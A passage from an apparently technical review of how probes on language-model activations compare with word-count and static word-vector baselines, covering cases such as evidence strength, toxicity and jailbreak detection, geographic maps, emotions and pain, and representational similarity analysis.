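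Another of their baselines undermines that conclusion. A probe on the token embeddings at layer 0, which hold no information about the rest of the sentence, also scored 0.88. Most English words have one usual part of speech, and embeddings of nouns tend to be similar, so real labels are easier to learn than random ones even without context. The gap of 34 points rules out pure memorisation, but the words themselves may still explain the result. A probe on the original activations at layer 30 scored 0.92, so context seems to add about four points.

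### Clinical evidence: a case where words win

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tests whether activations show how strongly research supports a medical claim. The data include 20,611 claims, each with one of four grades from high to very low. For each of 22 open models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, Tayebi Arasteh trained a logistic regression on the activation at the claim's last token, chose the best layer using one set of claims, and computed the final scores on a separate set of 3,093. The scores are AUCs multiplied by 100 and averaged over the four grades, so random guessing would score about 50.

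The activations scored well above that in every model, with a median of 71.8, compared with 44.8 when the labels were shuffled. But TF-IDF, a text-only baseline that uses no language model, scored 78.9, higher than the best model's 75.7. The activation scores alone are therefore not good evidence that language models represent evidence strength.

Conditional probing led to the same conclusion. Adding the activations to the word-count prediction lowered the score by 5.6 points on average, and none of the 22 models improved on word counts. With thousands of activation weights to learn from 14,425 training claims, the classifier probably fitted noise instead of giving unhelpful features zero weight. The activations may still hold information that the word counts lack, but any gain from it was too small for this classifier to find. A classifier with just two inputs, the prediction from words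 and the prediction from activations, would be a more sensitive test.

Tayebi Arasteh also used rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The ranking of claims from the activations had a median correlation of 0.372 with the true grades. Tayebi Arasteh then partialled out the words by removing from both rankings whatever the word-count score predicts and correlating what remained. The correlation fell to 0.114.

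Tayebi Arasteh reports that the remaining correlation is not significant in any of the models, which is hard to reconcile with the sample size. With 3,093 claims, unrelated rankings would typically give a correlation within about 0.018 of zero, and 0.114 is more than six times that. The safer conclusion is that a small correlation remains. It may still come from the wording of the claims, because a TF-IDF classifier doesn't capture all the information in the words.

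A further test measured how accurately each method identified the higher-graded of two claims. The activations were 8 to 9 points less accurate than the word counts, whether or not the two claims had similar wording. The most informative pairs would be nearly identical claims with different grades, but the corpus contains almost none.

The labels favour word counts. About 96% of the graded claims come from Trialstreamer, a database of trial reports, with grades based on an automated estimate of each trial's risk of bias. The top quarter are graded moderate, the middle half low and the bottom quarter very low. Nearly all the high-grade claims come from two small sources with their own sentence templates, one of which contains the phrase "is an effective community health intervention for". Such templates are easy to detect from word counts, and the high grade makes up a quarter of the average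 score although only 77 test claims have it. The study shows that these particular labels largely reflect wording. Testing whether models represent evidence strength in some other way would require claims whose grade is independent of their wording.

### Toxicity, jailbreaks and sentiment

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) report scores for several properties that developers might want to monitor. They trained probes on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, then transferred them to other models using a linear map learned from unlabelled texts. Their TF-IDF baseline uses single words and pairs of adjacent words.

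| Property | TF-IDF | Probe on Qwen2.5-7B | Transferred to Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.932 |
| Toxicity | 0.903 | 0.976 | 0.952 |
| Content moderation | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.836 |
| Sentiment | 0.834 | 0.975 | 0.966 |

The activations have no advantage over word counts for jailbreak attempts. Every jailbreak in the test set contained at least one of the 50 words that TF-IDF found most predictive, so when Lee and Kondor removed all texts with those words, no jailbreaks were left. The probes clearly beat the word counts for sentiment.

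Toxicity falls in between. Removing the texts that contain the 50 most predictive words lowered TF-IDF's score from 0.904 to 0.751 but slightly raised the transferred probe's, from 0.951 to 0.969. This test is bound to hurt TF-IDF more, because Lee and Kondor took the 50 words from TF-IDF's list. On toxic and harmless texts with similar vocabulary, TF-IDF scored 0.706 and the probe 0.852.

A text classifier that does poorly on harder texts can also improve if it trains on texts like them. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), TF-IDF classifiers trained on a broad collection scored 0.976–0.987 on similar texts but only 0.535–0.567 on closely matched pairs. Text-only classifiers trained on other matched pairs scored 0.865–0.955, and the activations of three models had no measurable advantage over them on the pairs where the two were compared. The words in the matched pairs were informative, but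 the original classifiers had learned to rely on different ones. A low TF-IDF score on matched texts is therefore weak evidence that activations hold information the words lack, unless the classifier has trained on such texts. Choo and colleagues' results on deceptive requests have the same limitation, because their word-count classifiers trained only on ordinary requests.

### Steps in mathematical reasoning

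Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, studied eight types of step that models write out when solving mathematical problems, such as arithmetic, recalling a formula, and decomposition (splitting a problem into smaller ones). GPT-5 labeled the steps, and its labels matched those of the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 sampled steps.

| Model | Position in the solution | Best word counts | Activations |
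|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

The activations do better than word counts in all three models, except on decomposition, which models tend to express in stock phrases. For decomposition, word counts do slightly better on a measure that puts more weight on precision when examples are rare.

The activation probe's lead over the text classifiers does not seem to come from its different method. A simpler probe that compares each step with the average of its type scored 0.938, 0.914 and 0.872 on the three models.

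A more serious problem is that the text classifiers use only the words in a step, while the activations also depend on everything before it. When Jeong and colleagues prevented the first token of a step from attending to the 30 tokens before it, that token's score for the correct type fell. Earlier words may therefore account for part of the activations' lead. A stronger baseline would include the step's position and word counts from the preceding text.

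Jeong and colleagues also compared each step with one that had similar wording but a different type, and with another that had different wording but the same type. On the probe's scale, the step of the same type was typically closer for all eight types, and the result was statistically clear for five. However, they had trained the probe to separate the types, so this is weak evidence about distances between the original activations.

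### Making the comparison fair

Activations have an advantage over word counts when the training set is small. In Lee and Kondor's data, TF-IDF scored 0.668 on toxicity with 25 labelled texts, 0.836 with 500, and 0.904 with all 5,000 or so. Word counts treat every word separately, so a classifier trained on them learns nothing about *moron* from a labelled text containing *idiot*. The two words are likely to be close together in a model's activations, so a probe can generalise from one to the other. Lee and Kondor stress that their transferred probes need no labels for the new model, but the labels that trained the original probe could also train TF-IDF, because the texts are the same for every model.

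Activations and word counts also differ in their number of features. An activation in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, Lee and Kondor's TF-IDF vocabulary has up to 10,000 entries, and the vectors of Bondielli and colleagues have about 130,000. When features outnumber labelled texts, a linear classifier can usually fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random, so only scores on new texts are informative. Researchers limit overfitting with a penalty on large weights. They should tune it separately for activations and word counts, because the same penalty affects features with large and small values differently.

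Picking the highest-scoring layer can inflate the probe's score. Suppose each of 33 layers has a true AUC of 0.80, and the measured values vary independently around it with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the 33 would then average about 0.84. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers tend to err in the same direction, but TF-IDF gets no such boost because it has no layers to choose from. Tayebi Arasteh and Sadhu et al. both avoided this problem by choosing the layer on separate data. Sadhu et al. also compared their probe with random directions chosen by a matching selection procedure. On OmniCompliance the random directions reached 0.714, so the probe's 0.952 is less impressive than it would seem next to the chance level of 0.5.

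The word-count baseline and the activation probe should also use the same kind of classifier. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), TF-IDF did significantly worse than an activation probe. But that probe could learn which tokens to weight most heavily, so some of its advantage may come from the classifier rather than the activations.

The comparison sometimes favors word counts. TF-IDF uses every word of a medical claim, whereas Tayebi Arasteh's probes used only the activation at the last token. Averaging the activations over all the tokens would be a useful check, because at layer 0 this average is a weighted sum of token counts.

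Whether word counts do as well can depend on how the texts are divided for testing. *Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content*, a blog post about Llama 3.2 3B, describes an attempt to tell apart five styles of reasoning from measurements of the model's internal state. Overall, word counts came within two points of these measurements. When whole topics were held out for testing, word counts fell to 14%, below the 20% expected from guessing, while the internal measurements reached 78%. The evidence is weak because the sample was small and the second comparison also used a different classifier.

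### Why beating word counts supports only claim A

If a probe outperforms word counts, that supports claim A, that surface overlap does not explain the result, though the baselines should also cover spelling, length, template and word order. It does not support claim B. In TF-IDF, *hound* is no more similar to *dog* than to *bank*, so the probe may do better only because the model's embeddings group related words, as static word vectors also do. Lee and Kondor attribute the probe's advantage on sentiment to composition, as when "not bad" expresses approval, but their baseline counted adjacent word pairs, so it could also use "not bad" as a feature. The advantage might instead come from embeddings that group similar words such as *dull* and *dreary*, which a baseline of static vectors would capture.

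Beating a word-count baseline also doesn't show which property a probe detects. On the OmniCompliance cases left out of training, Sadhu and colleagues' probe beat TF-IDF by 0.26. But its detection accuracy did not change when they deleted the rule from the text or replaced it with another. The probe was detecting general signs of wrongdoing in the case, regardless of what the rule required.

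## Checking against fixed word vectors

A researcher can test claim B by repeating an analysis with static word vectors in place of activations. The new score shows how much of the original result can be reproduced from fixed word associations alone.

### What a static vector stores

In effect, training GloVe or Word2Vec adjusts the vectors until the dot product of two words' vectors roughly matches the pair's entry in the co-occurrence table, $\log(P_{ij}/(P_iP_j))$. The dot product should be about 0.69 for two words that occur together twice as often as chance, and zero for two that occur together at the chance rate. The vectors typically have 300 dimensions and the vocabulary has hundreds of thousands of words, so the vectors can match only the strongest patterns in the table.

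A small example shows how counts become geometry. Suppose the table for the four seasons holds 1 for each season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. If winter is (1, 0), spring (0, 1), summer (−1, 0) and autumn (0, −1), the dot products of these vectors equal the table's entries. The four points lie on a circle in calendar order, although the table contains no dates.

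Researchers represent a name or a sentence by averaging the vectors of its words. The average loses word order and doesn't resolve ambiguous words. For example, the average for "Iowa's Dallas County", a name in the data discussed below, includes the vector for *Dallas*. That vector mostly reflects text about the city in Texas, and the other words in the name don't change it.

Barenholtz therefore treats the performance of averaged static vectors as a lower bound on what word associations can predict. Anything these vectors can predict was available before any network processed the input. But if a model does better, the improvement may still come from word associations, because the model has learned from far more text and its associations can be specific to one sense of a word, which a single vector per word does not allow.

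### The claim that models hold a map

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) reports the best-known decoding result of this kind. Gurnee and Tegmark collected six sets of names, including 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures, and ran each name through the Llama-2 models. They trained ridge regressions, which are linear probes with a penalty on large weights, to predict a place's latitude and longitude or a figure's year of death from the activation at the name's last token. On names left out of training, R² was 0.88–0.91 for places and 0.79–0.84 for figures, and larger models did better. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Gurnee and Tegmark took their results as evidence that models learn representations of the real world that are more coherent than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics".

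They also described how the result could mislead. Suppose a model has only a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. A probe can give each feature a weight equal to that country's latitude, and will then put every place at the centre of its country. The map would come from the probe's training labels, because the model represents only which country each place is in.

To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time. They measured the error of each prediction as the share of other places that the probe put closer to the true location, so random guessing would give 0.5. For Llama-2-7B, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.170 when the country was missing from the training data. The probes tended to get the missing country's relative position right but not its absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a map, because a hierarchy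 of features for larger regions could produce the same pattern.

They did not try static vectors on their data. In 2021, Bastien Liétard and colleagues had found that BERT and GPT-2 predicted city coordinates no better than Word2Vec, but that study covered only small models and a few hundred cities.

### The same names without a model

Barenholtz ran the missing comparison with fixed word vectors, using the same names, kind of probe and split between training and test names. Averaged vectors from GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText reached an R² of 0.50–0.59 on coordinates and 0.42–0.57 on year of death. Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B scored about the same on coordinates at layer 0, and averaging their token embeddings over the whole name gave 0.52–0.60 on both targets. A probe can therefore explain roughly half the variance before the model's layers process the name. The rise to Llama-2's 0.88 on coordinates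 comes from the later layers.

A place name's closeness to ordinary words can indicate the place's latitude or longitude. Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors are closer to the names of places farther in one direction. Names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as *learnt* and *organising*, names of western places to *ucla* and *purdue*, and names of southern places to *dengue* and *madagascar*. For some of these words, closeness correlates with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45.

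A second baseline deals with ambiguous names. Wikipedia2Vec gives every Wikipedia article its own static vector, trained to predict the words around links to that article and the articles it shares links with, so the city of Dallas and a county called Dallas have different vectors. These vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures, and the table covers only those items.

| Description of the name | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
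|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec words, averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors have nearly the same R² as Pythia on places, and their R² on year of death is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2's. They do worse by median error, which on places is twice Pythia's. R² depends on squared errors, so putting a few places on the wrong continent can lower it as much as many moderate errors. Pythia probably locates most places roughly correctly and some very badly, while the entity vectors are probably moderately wrong about almost all of them.

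### Sorting by country and ordering within countries

Barenholtz then asked what makes up the models' lead over static vectors. One comparison uses an oracle, a predictor that is given each place's true country and predicts the average coordinates of that country's training places. It reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. The equivalent oracle for historical figures, which is given the century of death, reaches an R² that rounds to 1.00.

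A second measure tests order within a country. It subtracts each country's average from the predictions and from the true values, then correlates what is left. If two French towns lie at latitudes 44 and 50 and a probe predicts 30 and 36, both pairs become −3 and +3. The correlation is perfect even though the probe is off by 14 degrees for each town. The oracle scores zero because it gives both towns the same latitude. On all the test places that GloVe covers, Llama-2 scores 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, Pythia 0.20 and 0.12, and GloVe 0.06 and 0.05. Within centuries, nothing scores above 0.12.

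Barenholtz concludes that the models' advantage lies mostly in coarse sorting, which richer word associations should also improve. This conclusion is almost guaranteed when the measure is R². If 96% of the variance in latitude lies between countries, perfect order within countries can add only four percentage points to R². Llama-2 leads GloVe by 41 points on latitude, so nearly all of that lead had to come from differences between countries, whether or not the model holds a map. The correlations within countries are better evidence, and on those Llama-2 is well ahead of GloVe, though far from accurate.

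Barenholtz also held out one continent at a time, training on the other four. Every representation did worse than guessing the average coordinates of the held-out places. Llama-2 had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and the entity vectors had −0.03 and −0.68. With the Americas held out, the word vectors and the two models all had median longitude errors of more than 140 degrees.

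This counts against an accurate flat map, in which latitude and longitude each lie along a straight direction, because the same weights would work on every continent. It is weaker evidence against a globe. Longitude jumps from +180 to −180 degrees at the date line, so no linear formula can recover it from positions on a sphere. Even a model with a perfect globe could fail if the Americas were missing from the training data. Predicting three-dimensional positions on the globe would be a fairer test.

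The language models had a small advantage when the probes had to predict death years from a block of history left out of training. Llama-2 reached an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while GloVe, Word2Vec and the entity vectors were all below zero.

### Subtracting what static vectors predict

Barenholtz also tested how much of the models' score depends on the part of the activations that static vectors can predict. Let $S$ be the matrix of static vectors, with one row per name, and $A$ the matrix of activations.

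1. Using the training names, fit a linear map $B$ that predicts each activation from the name's static vector.
2. For every name, subtract the prediction from the activation, which leaves the remainder $E = A - SB$.
3. Train a new probe on $E$ and score it on the test names.
4. As controls, remove random directions that carry the same share of the variance, and repeat the first three steps with static vectors assigned to the wrong names.

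The predicted part made up a third or less of the variance in the activations. Removing it lowered Llama-2's R² on coordinates from 0.88 to 0.27–0.39, depending on the coordinate and the set of static vectors, and its R² on year of death from 0.78 to 0.29–0.33. Neither control changed the scores much, so removing that much variance does not by itself explain the drop.

The fall is large, but the earlier scores already imply it. In ordinary linear regression, $E$ is uncorrelated with $S$, so their separate scores add up to the score of a probe that has both the static vectors and the activations:

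$$R^2(S\text{ and }A) = R^2(S) + R^2(E).$$

Barenholtz found that adding static vectors to the activations raised R² by at most 0.01, so together they score about 0.88 for Llama-2. Static vectors alone score about 0.47–0.59 on the two coordinates, which leaves 0.29–0.41 for the remainder, close to what he observed. The match is not exact because the regressions penalise large weights and are scored on new names. The same subtraction would lower the score of a model with a perfect map from 1 to about 0.5, so it cannot show that a model's geography consists of word associations. Like Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing, it measures how much the activations add to the static vectors.

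In a second, more informative subtraction, Barenholtz gave each country its own yes-or-no variable and removed from the activations everything these variables predict linearly. R² fell to 0.01 or less, as expected, since country accounts for 96% of the variance. But a new probe trained on what remained was better at ordering places within countries than the original probe. For Llama-2, the correlations rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude, and Pythia's rose to 0.47 and 0.49. The original probe was trained to minimise error over the whole world, so its fit favoured differences between countries over differences within them. The activations therefore contain considerably more order within countries than its scores suggested.

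Barenholtz then removed what the static vectors predict beyond country. Llama-2's correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 after a matching random removal. The static vectors therefore share part of Llama-2's order within countries, but most of that order remains after the removal.

Some of that remaining order may still come from coarse sorting on a smaller scale. According to Gurnee and Tegmark, about a quarter of the place names came with a state or province, which they moved to the front of the name, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". A model can order such places by state without representing where in the state they are. Large countries also dominate the measure because their places are farther apart.

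### Why word counts contain maps and circles

The derivation of the circle of months by Karkada and colleagues is one case of a more general argument. Give each word $i$ in a family a position $x_i$, such as a date or a point on a map. The main assumption is that

$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\,C\big(\text{dist}(x_i,x_j)\big),$$

which means that how far two words exceed chance depends only on the distance between them. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both words by the same amount leaves the value unchanged.

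On a cycle, the eigenvectors of the table are waves because each row repeats the one before it, shifted along by one place, and shifting a sine wave gives a mixture of a sine and a cosine of the same frequency. Each main coordinate of the word vectors is one such wave, with an amplitude equal to the square root of its eigenvalue. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, over a typical range $\sigma$, a wave of frequency $k$ has an amplitude proportional to

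$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2k^2}}.$$

Slow waves therefore dominate. For months, the first pair of waves forms a circle. The next wave completes two cycles a year and bends the circle into a saddle. Historical years do not wrap around, so their waves give an open curve with ripples. Places vary in two dimensions and form a curved sheet. Karkada and colleagues tested this on the 48 contiguous US states. In word vectors and in activations of Gemma 2 2B, the strongest patterns varied slowly across the country, much as the theory predicts. The exceptions included a pattern in Gemma that only separated two-token state names from the rest.

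The theory also explains why linear probes work on curved arrangements. A sum of slow waves can approximate a straight line, so a weighted sum of the coordinates recovers the date or the latitude. If the probe uses $r$ waves for a concept with $D$ dimensions, the squared error shrinks roughly as $r^{-1/D}$.

Karkada and colleagues also tested whether other seasonal words are enough to keep the months in a circle. They built vectors from a table of only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, with every month-to-month entry set to its chance value. The months were still in calendar order. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from *one* to *seventeen*, the order disappeared. The seasonal pattern gets stronger with more seasonal words, so in the full vocabulary, changing the 144 month-to-month entries hardly affects it.

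The same reasoning may explain why Barenholtz could not remove geography from the static vectors by targeting obvious words. Removing the 20 main directions of the country-name vectors lowered GloVe's R² on latitude from 0.47 by only 0.095. Doing the same with matched random words lowered it by 0.032 on average.

Real text doesn't always fit the assumption. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss them. *May* sits off the circle of months because it is also a verb. In Gemma 2 2B, this distortion persists through all the layers if the prompt is only the name of the month. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", it fades through successive layers. A static vector can't capture this correction, because the correction depends on the other words in the prompt.

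Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, apply the same approach to categories. Words that are close in a hierarchy of categories, such as *tree* and *plant*, occur together more often than distant ones. From this they derive that, after one general pattern, the strongest pattern should separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and weaker ones should separate birds from fish or flowers from trees. They found this order in Word2Vec-style vectors and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B. Those output vectors are also fixed, one per token, so the result concerns what the weights store rather than what the model computes from a text.

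The proofs cover only word vectors. The same pattern has been observed in activations, but not proved. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) acknowledge this limit for their own extension of the theory to other symmetries in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*.

### Richer associations or a map

The evidence on places and dates supports two readings. Language models may have learned the same kind of associations as static vectors, only better, or they may hold something more like a map.

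The strongest evidence for richer associations is how much static vectors improve without any processing of the input. On latitude, R² rises from 0.48 for averaged GloVe vectors to 0.61 for averaged Wikipedia2Vec vectors and 0.79 for entity vectors, which matches Pythia. The theory gives a reason to expect such gains, since better co-occurrence counts should show the underlying distances more clearly. Models' geographic knowledge also seems coarse. In a *GPSBench* (2026) task that required models to identify the place at given coordinates, they got the city wrong in 92.7% of cases, but named the right country in 80.4% of those.

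Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, found that a linear formula recovers the positions of 188 stars, constellations and other objects on the celestial sphere from a model's activations. Storan and colleagues looked for the same sphere in word counts from four stargazing books. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the true positions, the word counts scored 0.55 and Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, scored 0.92. Randomly reassigning the objects in the books gave 0.22. A simulation suggested that closing the gap would take 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind, which the model could plausibly have seen in training.

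However, Storan and colleagues picked those four books out of 24 because their word counts correlated with positions in the sky, so the books don't show that such text is typical. In 17 million words of general Wikipedia text, the correlation was only 0.01, because constellation names and similar names mostly have other meanings there. If the model's sphere comes from word associations, the model must separate the stargazing sense of these names from their other senses, which one static vector per word cannot do.

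The case for a map rests on precision. Llama-2's typical error on places is less than a third of the entity vectors' error, and most of its order within countries remains after removing everything static vectors predict. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes also place countries left out of their training data in roughly the right direction.

The entity vectors' scores are inflated because someone has already matched each name to the right Wikipedia article, whereas a model has to infer from the words "Iowa's Dallas County" which place is meant. That inference is computation over the input. The gap between 0.61 for averaged word vectors and 0.79 for entity vectors, both trained on the same corpus, suggests how much it adds to the score. The entity vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Barenholtz therefore presents them as proof that associations can be enough once the place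 is identified, not as a fair competitor to the model.

The two readings are also less opposed than Gurnee and Tegmark's question suggests. Karkada and colleagues argue that when co-occurrence depends on distance, it produces vectors from which a linear probe can recover coordinates, so superficial statistics can yield a literal map. The static baseline shows how much of the map could come from such statistics. In the sense used here, the private part of Llama-2's latitude R² is about 0.4 relative to averaged GloVe vectors and at least 0.1 relative to entity vectors.

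Barenholtz suggests distinguishing between the readings by using items whose described location or date differs from what their names and neighbouring words would suggest. For example, a passage might place a town called Vienna on the coast of Chile. If the decoded position matched the passage, the name's fixed associations could not explain it, but the static vectors of *coast* and *Chile* would still need checking.

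### Emotions and pain

Researchers have also decoded inner states from activations, where the worry about wording is more obvious because a sad story usually contains sad words. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, tried to avoid this problem by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character feels a given emotion, with a prompt that prohibited the emotion's name and its direct synonyms. The model's activations still predicted the emotion.

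The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz tested this protocol on 709 stories from an independent replication with twelve emotions. For each emotion, the direction was the average vector of its stories minus the average for the other emotions, after removing the main directions of variation in neutral dialogues. On topics left out of training, averaged static vectors separated each emotion from the other eleven with an AUC of 0.84–0.88. Using them to choose among all twelve emotions gave the right answer for 41–51% of the stories, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common emotion.

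The ban removes one word and its synonyms but leaves the vocabulary that usually surrounds them. In the original example for *desperate*, a man has lost his job, his wife has left him and he faces arrest. Words for such events often occur near *desperate* in other texts, so their static vectors are close to the vector for *desperate*. Barenholtz confirmed this by using only the static vector of the emotion's name, with no stories, and got an AUC of 0.75–0.80. On Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUC only slightly, from 0.79–0.82 to 0.78–0.81.

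These results show that the ban is an inadequate control, but they do not establish how Claude would compare with static vectors on the same stories. Sofroniew and colleagues also ran a better test of the model, in which they changed one quantity in a scenario and kept the wording almost constant.

In the dispute over pain, the original researchers have answered with a static baseline of their own. For *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) wrote 200 sentences, each ending with "I feel:". Half describe physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain, and half are controls that describe states such as fear, other negative emotions and harmless bodily sensations. For each of 25 open models, they built a pain direction by subtracting the average activation for the controls from the average for pain, and removed the main directions of variation among the controls. On new sentences,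 the pain directions separated pain from the controls with an AUC of 0.91–1.00.

Using the same method, Barenholtz got 0.85–0.88 from averaged static vectors, compared with 0.73 for the best keyword classifier in an independent review. The static vectors were worse at distinguishing pain from intense positive experiences, with an AUC of 0.66–0.71.

Barenholtz also used GloVe to reproduce the pain direction's low similarity to a fear direction, which had seemed to show that the direction was specific to pain. In the models, the cosine similarity is only 0.12, partly because the recipe subtracts fear sentences along with other controls. When Tagliabue and colleagues compared both pain and fear with neutral sentences instead, the similarity rose to 0.58. With GloVe, the similarities are 0.05 and 0.61, so this pattern comes from how the directions are constructed and from the vocabulary of the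 sentences.

In a later version of their work, Tagliabue and colleagues accept that static vectors separate the sentences, but they point to properties that static vectors lack. They used one set of sentences from rigid templates and another in freer language. They also projected 420 short conversations onto the pain direction, including some in which the user mistreats the model and others in which the user is suffering. The values are in standard deviations, except for the cosine similarity in the first row.

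| Property | 25 models, average | Four sets of static vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the pain directions from the two sets | 0.61 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Harm to the model minus the user's suffering | 1.03 | −0.44 to 0.30 |
| Pain sentences in the first person | 0.84 | 0.68 to 0.73 |
| Pain sentences in the third person | −0.07 | 0.29 to 1.15 |

They conclude that correlations between words alone cannot account for these properties. The figures rule out averaged static vectors as the explanation. But an average retains little information about who does what to whom, so it would probably fail on any contrast between self and other, whatever the subject. The result is good evidence that the models combine words with the roles of the people involved, but weaker evidence that they are representing pain in particular.

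Tagliabue and colleagues tested the effect of roles more directly by taking 60 conversations in which the user insults or belittles the model and redirecting the insults at the user, so that "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot". This changes the average word vector little, but the score on the pain direction fell in 22 to 24 of the 25 models, depending on the kind of insult. The score lost about half of its rise above neutral conversations, and the other half may still come from the wording. The researchers read the activation just before the model replies, so the direction may respond to harm aimed at whoever speaks next rather than at the model in particular.

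## Comparing whole arrangements while controlling for wording

A probe may use only one direction among thousands, so researchers test claims about the whole arrangement by comparing distance matrices. Neuroscientists developed this method, called representational similarity analysis, to compare brain recordings with computational models whose dimensions have no counterpart in the brain.

### Building and correlating the matrices

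The analysis uses three distance matrices for the same items, such as a set of cities.

- The model matrix contains the distances between activations at one layer and token position.
- The knowledge matrix contains distances from a source outside the model, such as kilometres on a map.
- The surface matrix contains differences in wording, such as the number of letter changes between names.

The distance between Vienna and Budapest is the same in both directions, so each matrix is symmetric about its diagonal. The researcher lists the entries above the diagonal (the upper triangle) of two matrices and correlates the lists. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the values follow a straight line, while Spearman's compares only their ranks. For Vienna, Budapest and Vientiane, the number of letter changes between names and the distances on the ground have a Pearson correlation of −0.35.

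A probe learns which dimensions to use, but a distance matrix weights them all in advance, so the result depends on the choice of distance. In *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated responses to 200 stimuli with 20 features each, and counted how often each method scored the true features higher than a rival set with five of them replaced. When the response was a weighted sum of features, regression did better than correlation-based distances compared using Spearman correlation, but not better than the same distances compared using Pearson correlation. When the response depended on the stimuli's arrangement through an S-shaped curve, correlation-based distances did better than regression, but Euclidean distances did not.

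A network's behaviour also does not fix the scale of its activations. Multiplying one coordinate of a hidden layer by 10 and dividing the weights applied to it by 10 changes the distances between activations but not the network's outputs. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) constructs two networks with identical outputs whose hidden-layer matrices have a rank correlation of −4/17, or about −0.24. Researchers should therefore choose a distance measure before seeing the results and check whether the conclusion holds under another.

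### Pairs that share an item

A set of 100 concepts has 4,950 pairs, and each concept belongs to 99 of them. If one concept has an unusual activation, perhaps because its name splits into many tokens, all 99 of its distances change together. An ordinary significance test treats the 4,950 distances as independent, so any correlation above about 0.03 would count as significant.

The error can be large. Suppose each distance is the sum of two numbers, one for each concept in the pair. The matrix then depends on only 100 values. The correlation between two unrelated matrices of this kind varies as much as a correlation over 100 observations, so the correct threshold is about 0.20.

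The Mantel test deals with this by shuffling concepts instead of distances. The researcher shuffles the concepts' names in one matrix, moving each row together with its column, and recomputes the correlation. Each concept's 99 distances stay together but are now under the wrong name. After 9,999 shuffles, the p-value is the share of all 10,000 correlations, including the original, that are at least as high as the original, so it can't be lower than 0.0001. Three cities allow only six arrangements of the names, so their p-value can't be below 1/6.

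Shuffling also shows what score unrelated arrangements would get, which is not always zero. Picozzi shuffled the items in middle-layer activations from ten models. The rank correlation of distance matrices fell to 0.001 on average, but centred kernel alignment, another common measure of similarity between representations, fell only to 0.316. The baseline for centred kernel alignment grows with the number of dimensions, so larger models can score higher even if their arrangements are no more alike.

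The same dependence affects predictions about new items. If a researcher divides pairs at random into training and test sets, almost every item appears in both. Dividing the items first and forming pairs only within each group keeps test items out of the training set.

### Removing the surface matrix

Suppose the model matrix correlates 0.60 with the knowledge matrix and 0.50 with the surface matrix, and the knowledge and surface matrices correlate 0.70 with each other. Cities with similar names might tend to be neighbours, for example, because they share a language. Part of the 0.60 could then come from spelling. Partialling out the surface matrix, as Tayebi Arasteh did with word counts, removes that part. With $M$, $K$ and $S$ for model, knowledge and surface, the partial correlation is

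$$r_{MK\cdot S}=\frac{r_{MK}-r_{MS}\,r_{KS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{MS}^2)(1-r_{KS}^2)}}=\frac{0.60-0.50\times0.70}{\sqrt{0.75\times0.51}}=0.40.$$

Regression gives the same information in another form. Surface distances alone explain 25% of the variance in the model matrix (0.50²), and adding the knowledge distances raises this to 37%. Regression is more convenient with several surface matrices, such as one each for spelling, length, template and shared words.

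Testing a partial correlation requires a different shuffle. The researcher wants to know whether knowledge adds anything beyond the link between the model matrix and the surface matrix, but shuffling the names in the model matrix would break that link too. The Freedman–Lane procedure preserves it by predicting the model matrix from the surface matrix, shuffling the names only in the remainder, and adding the prediction back. It then recomputes the partial correlation.

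### How a noisy surface measure creates private structure

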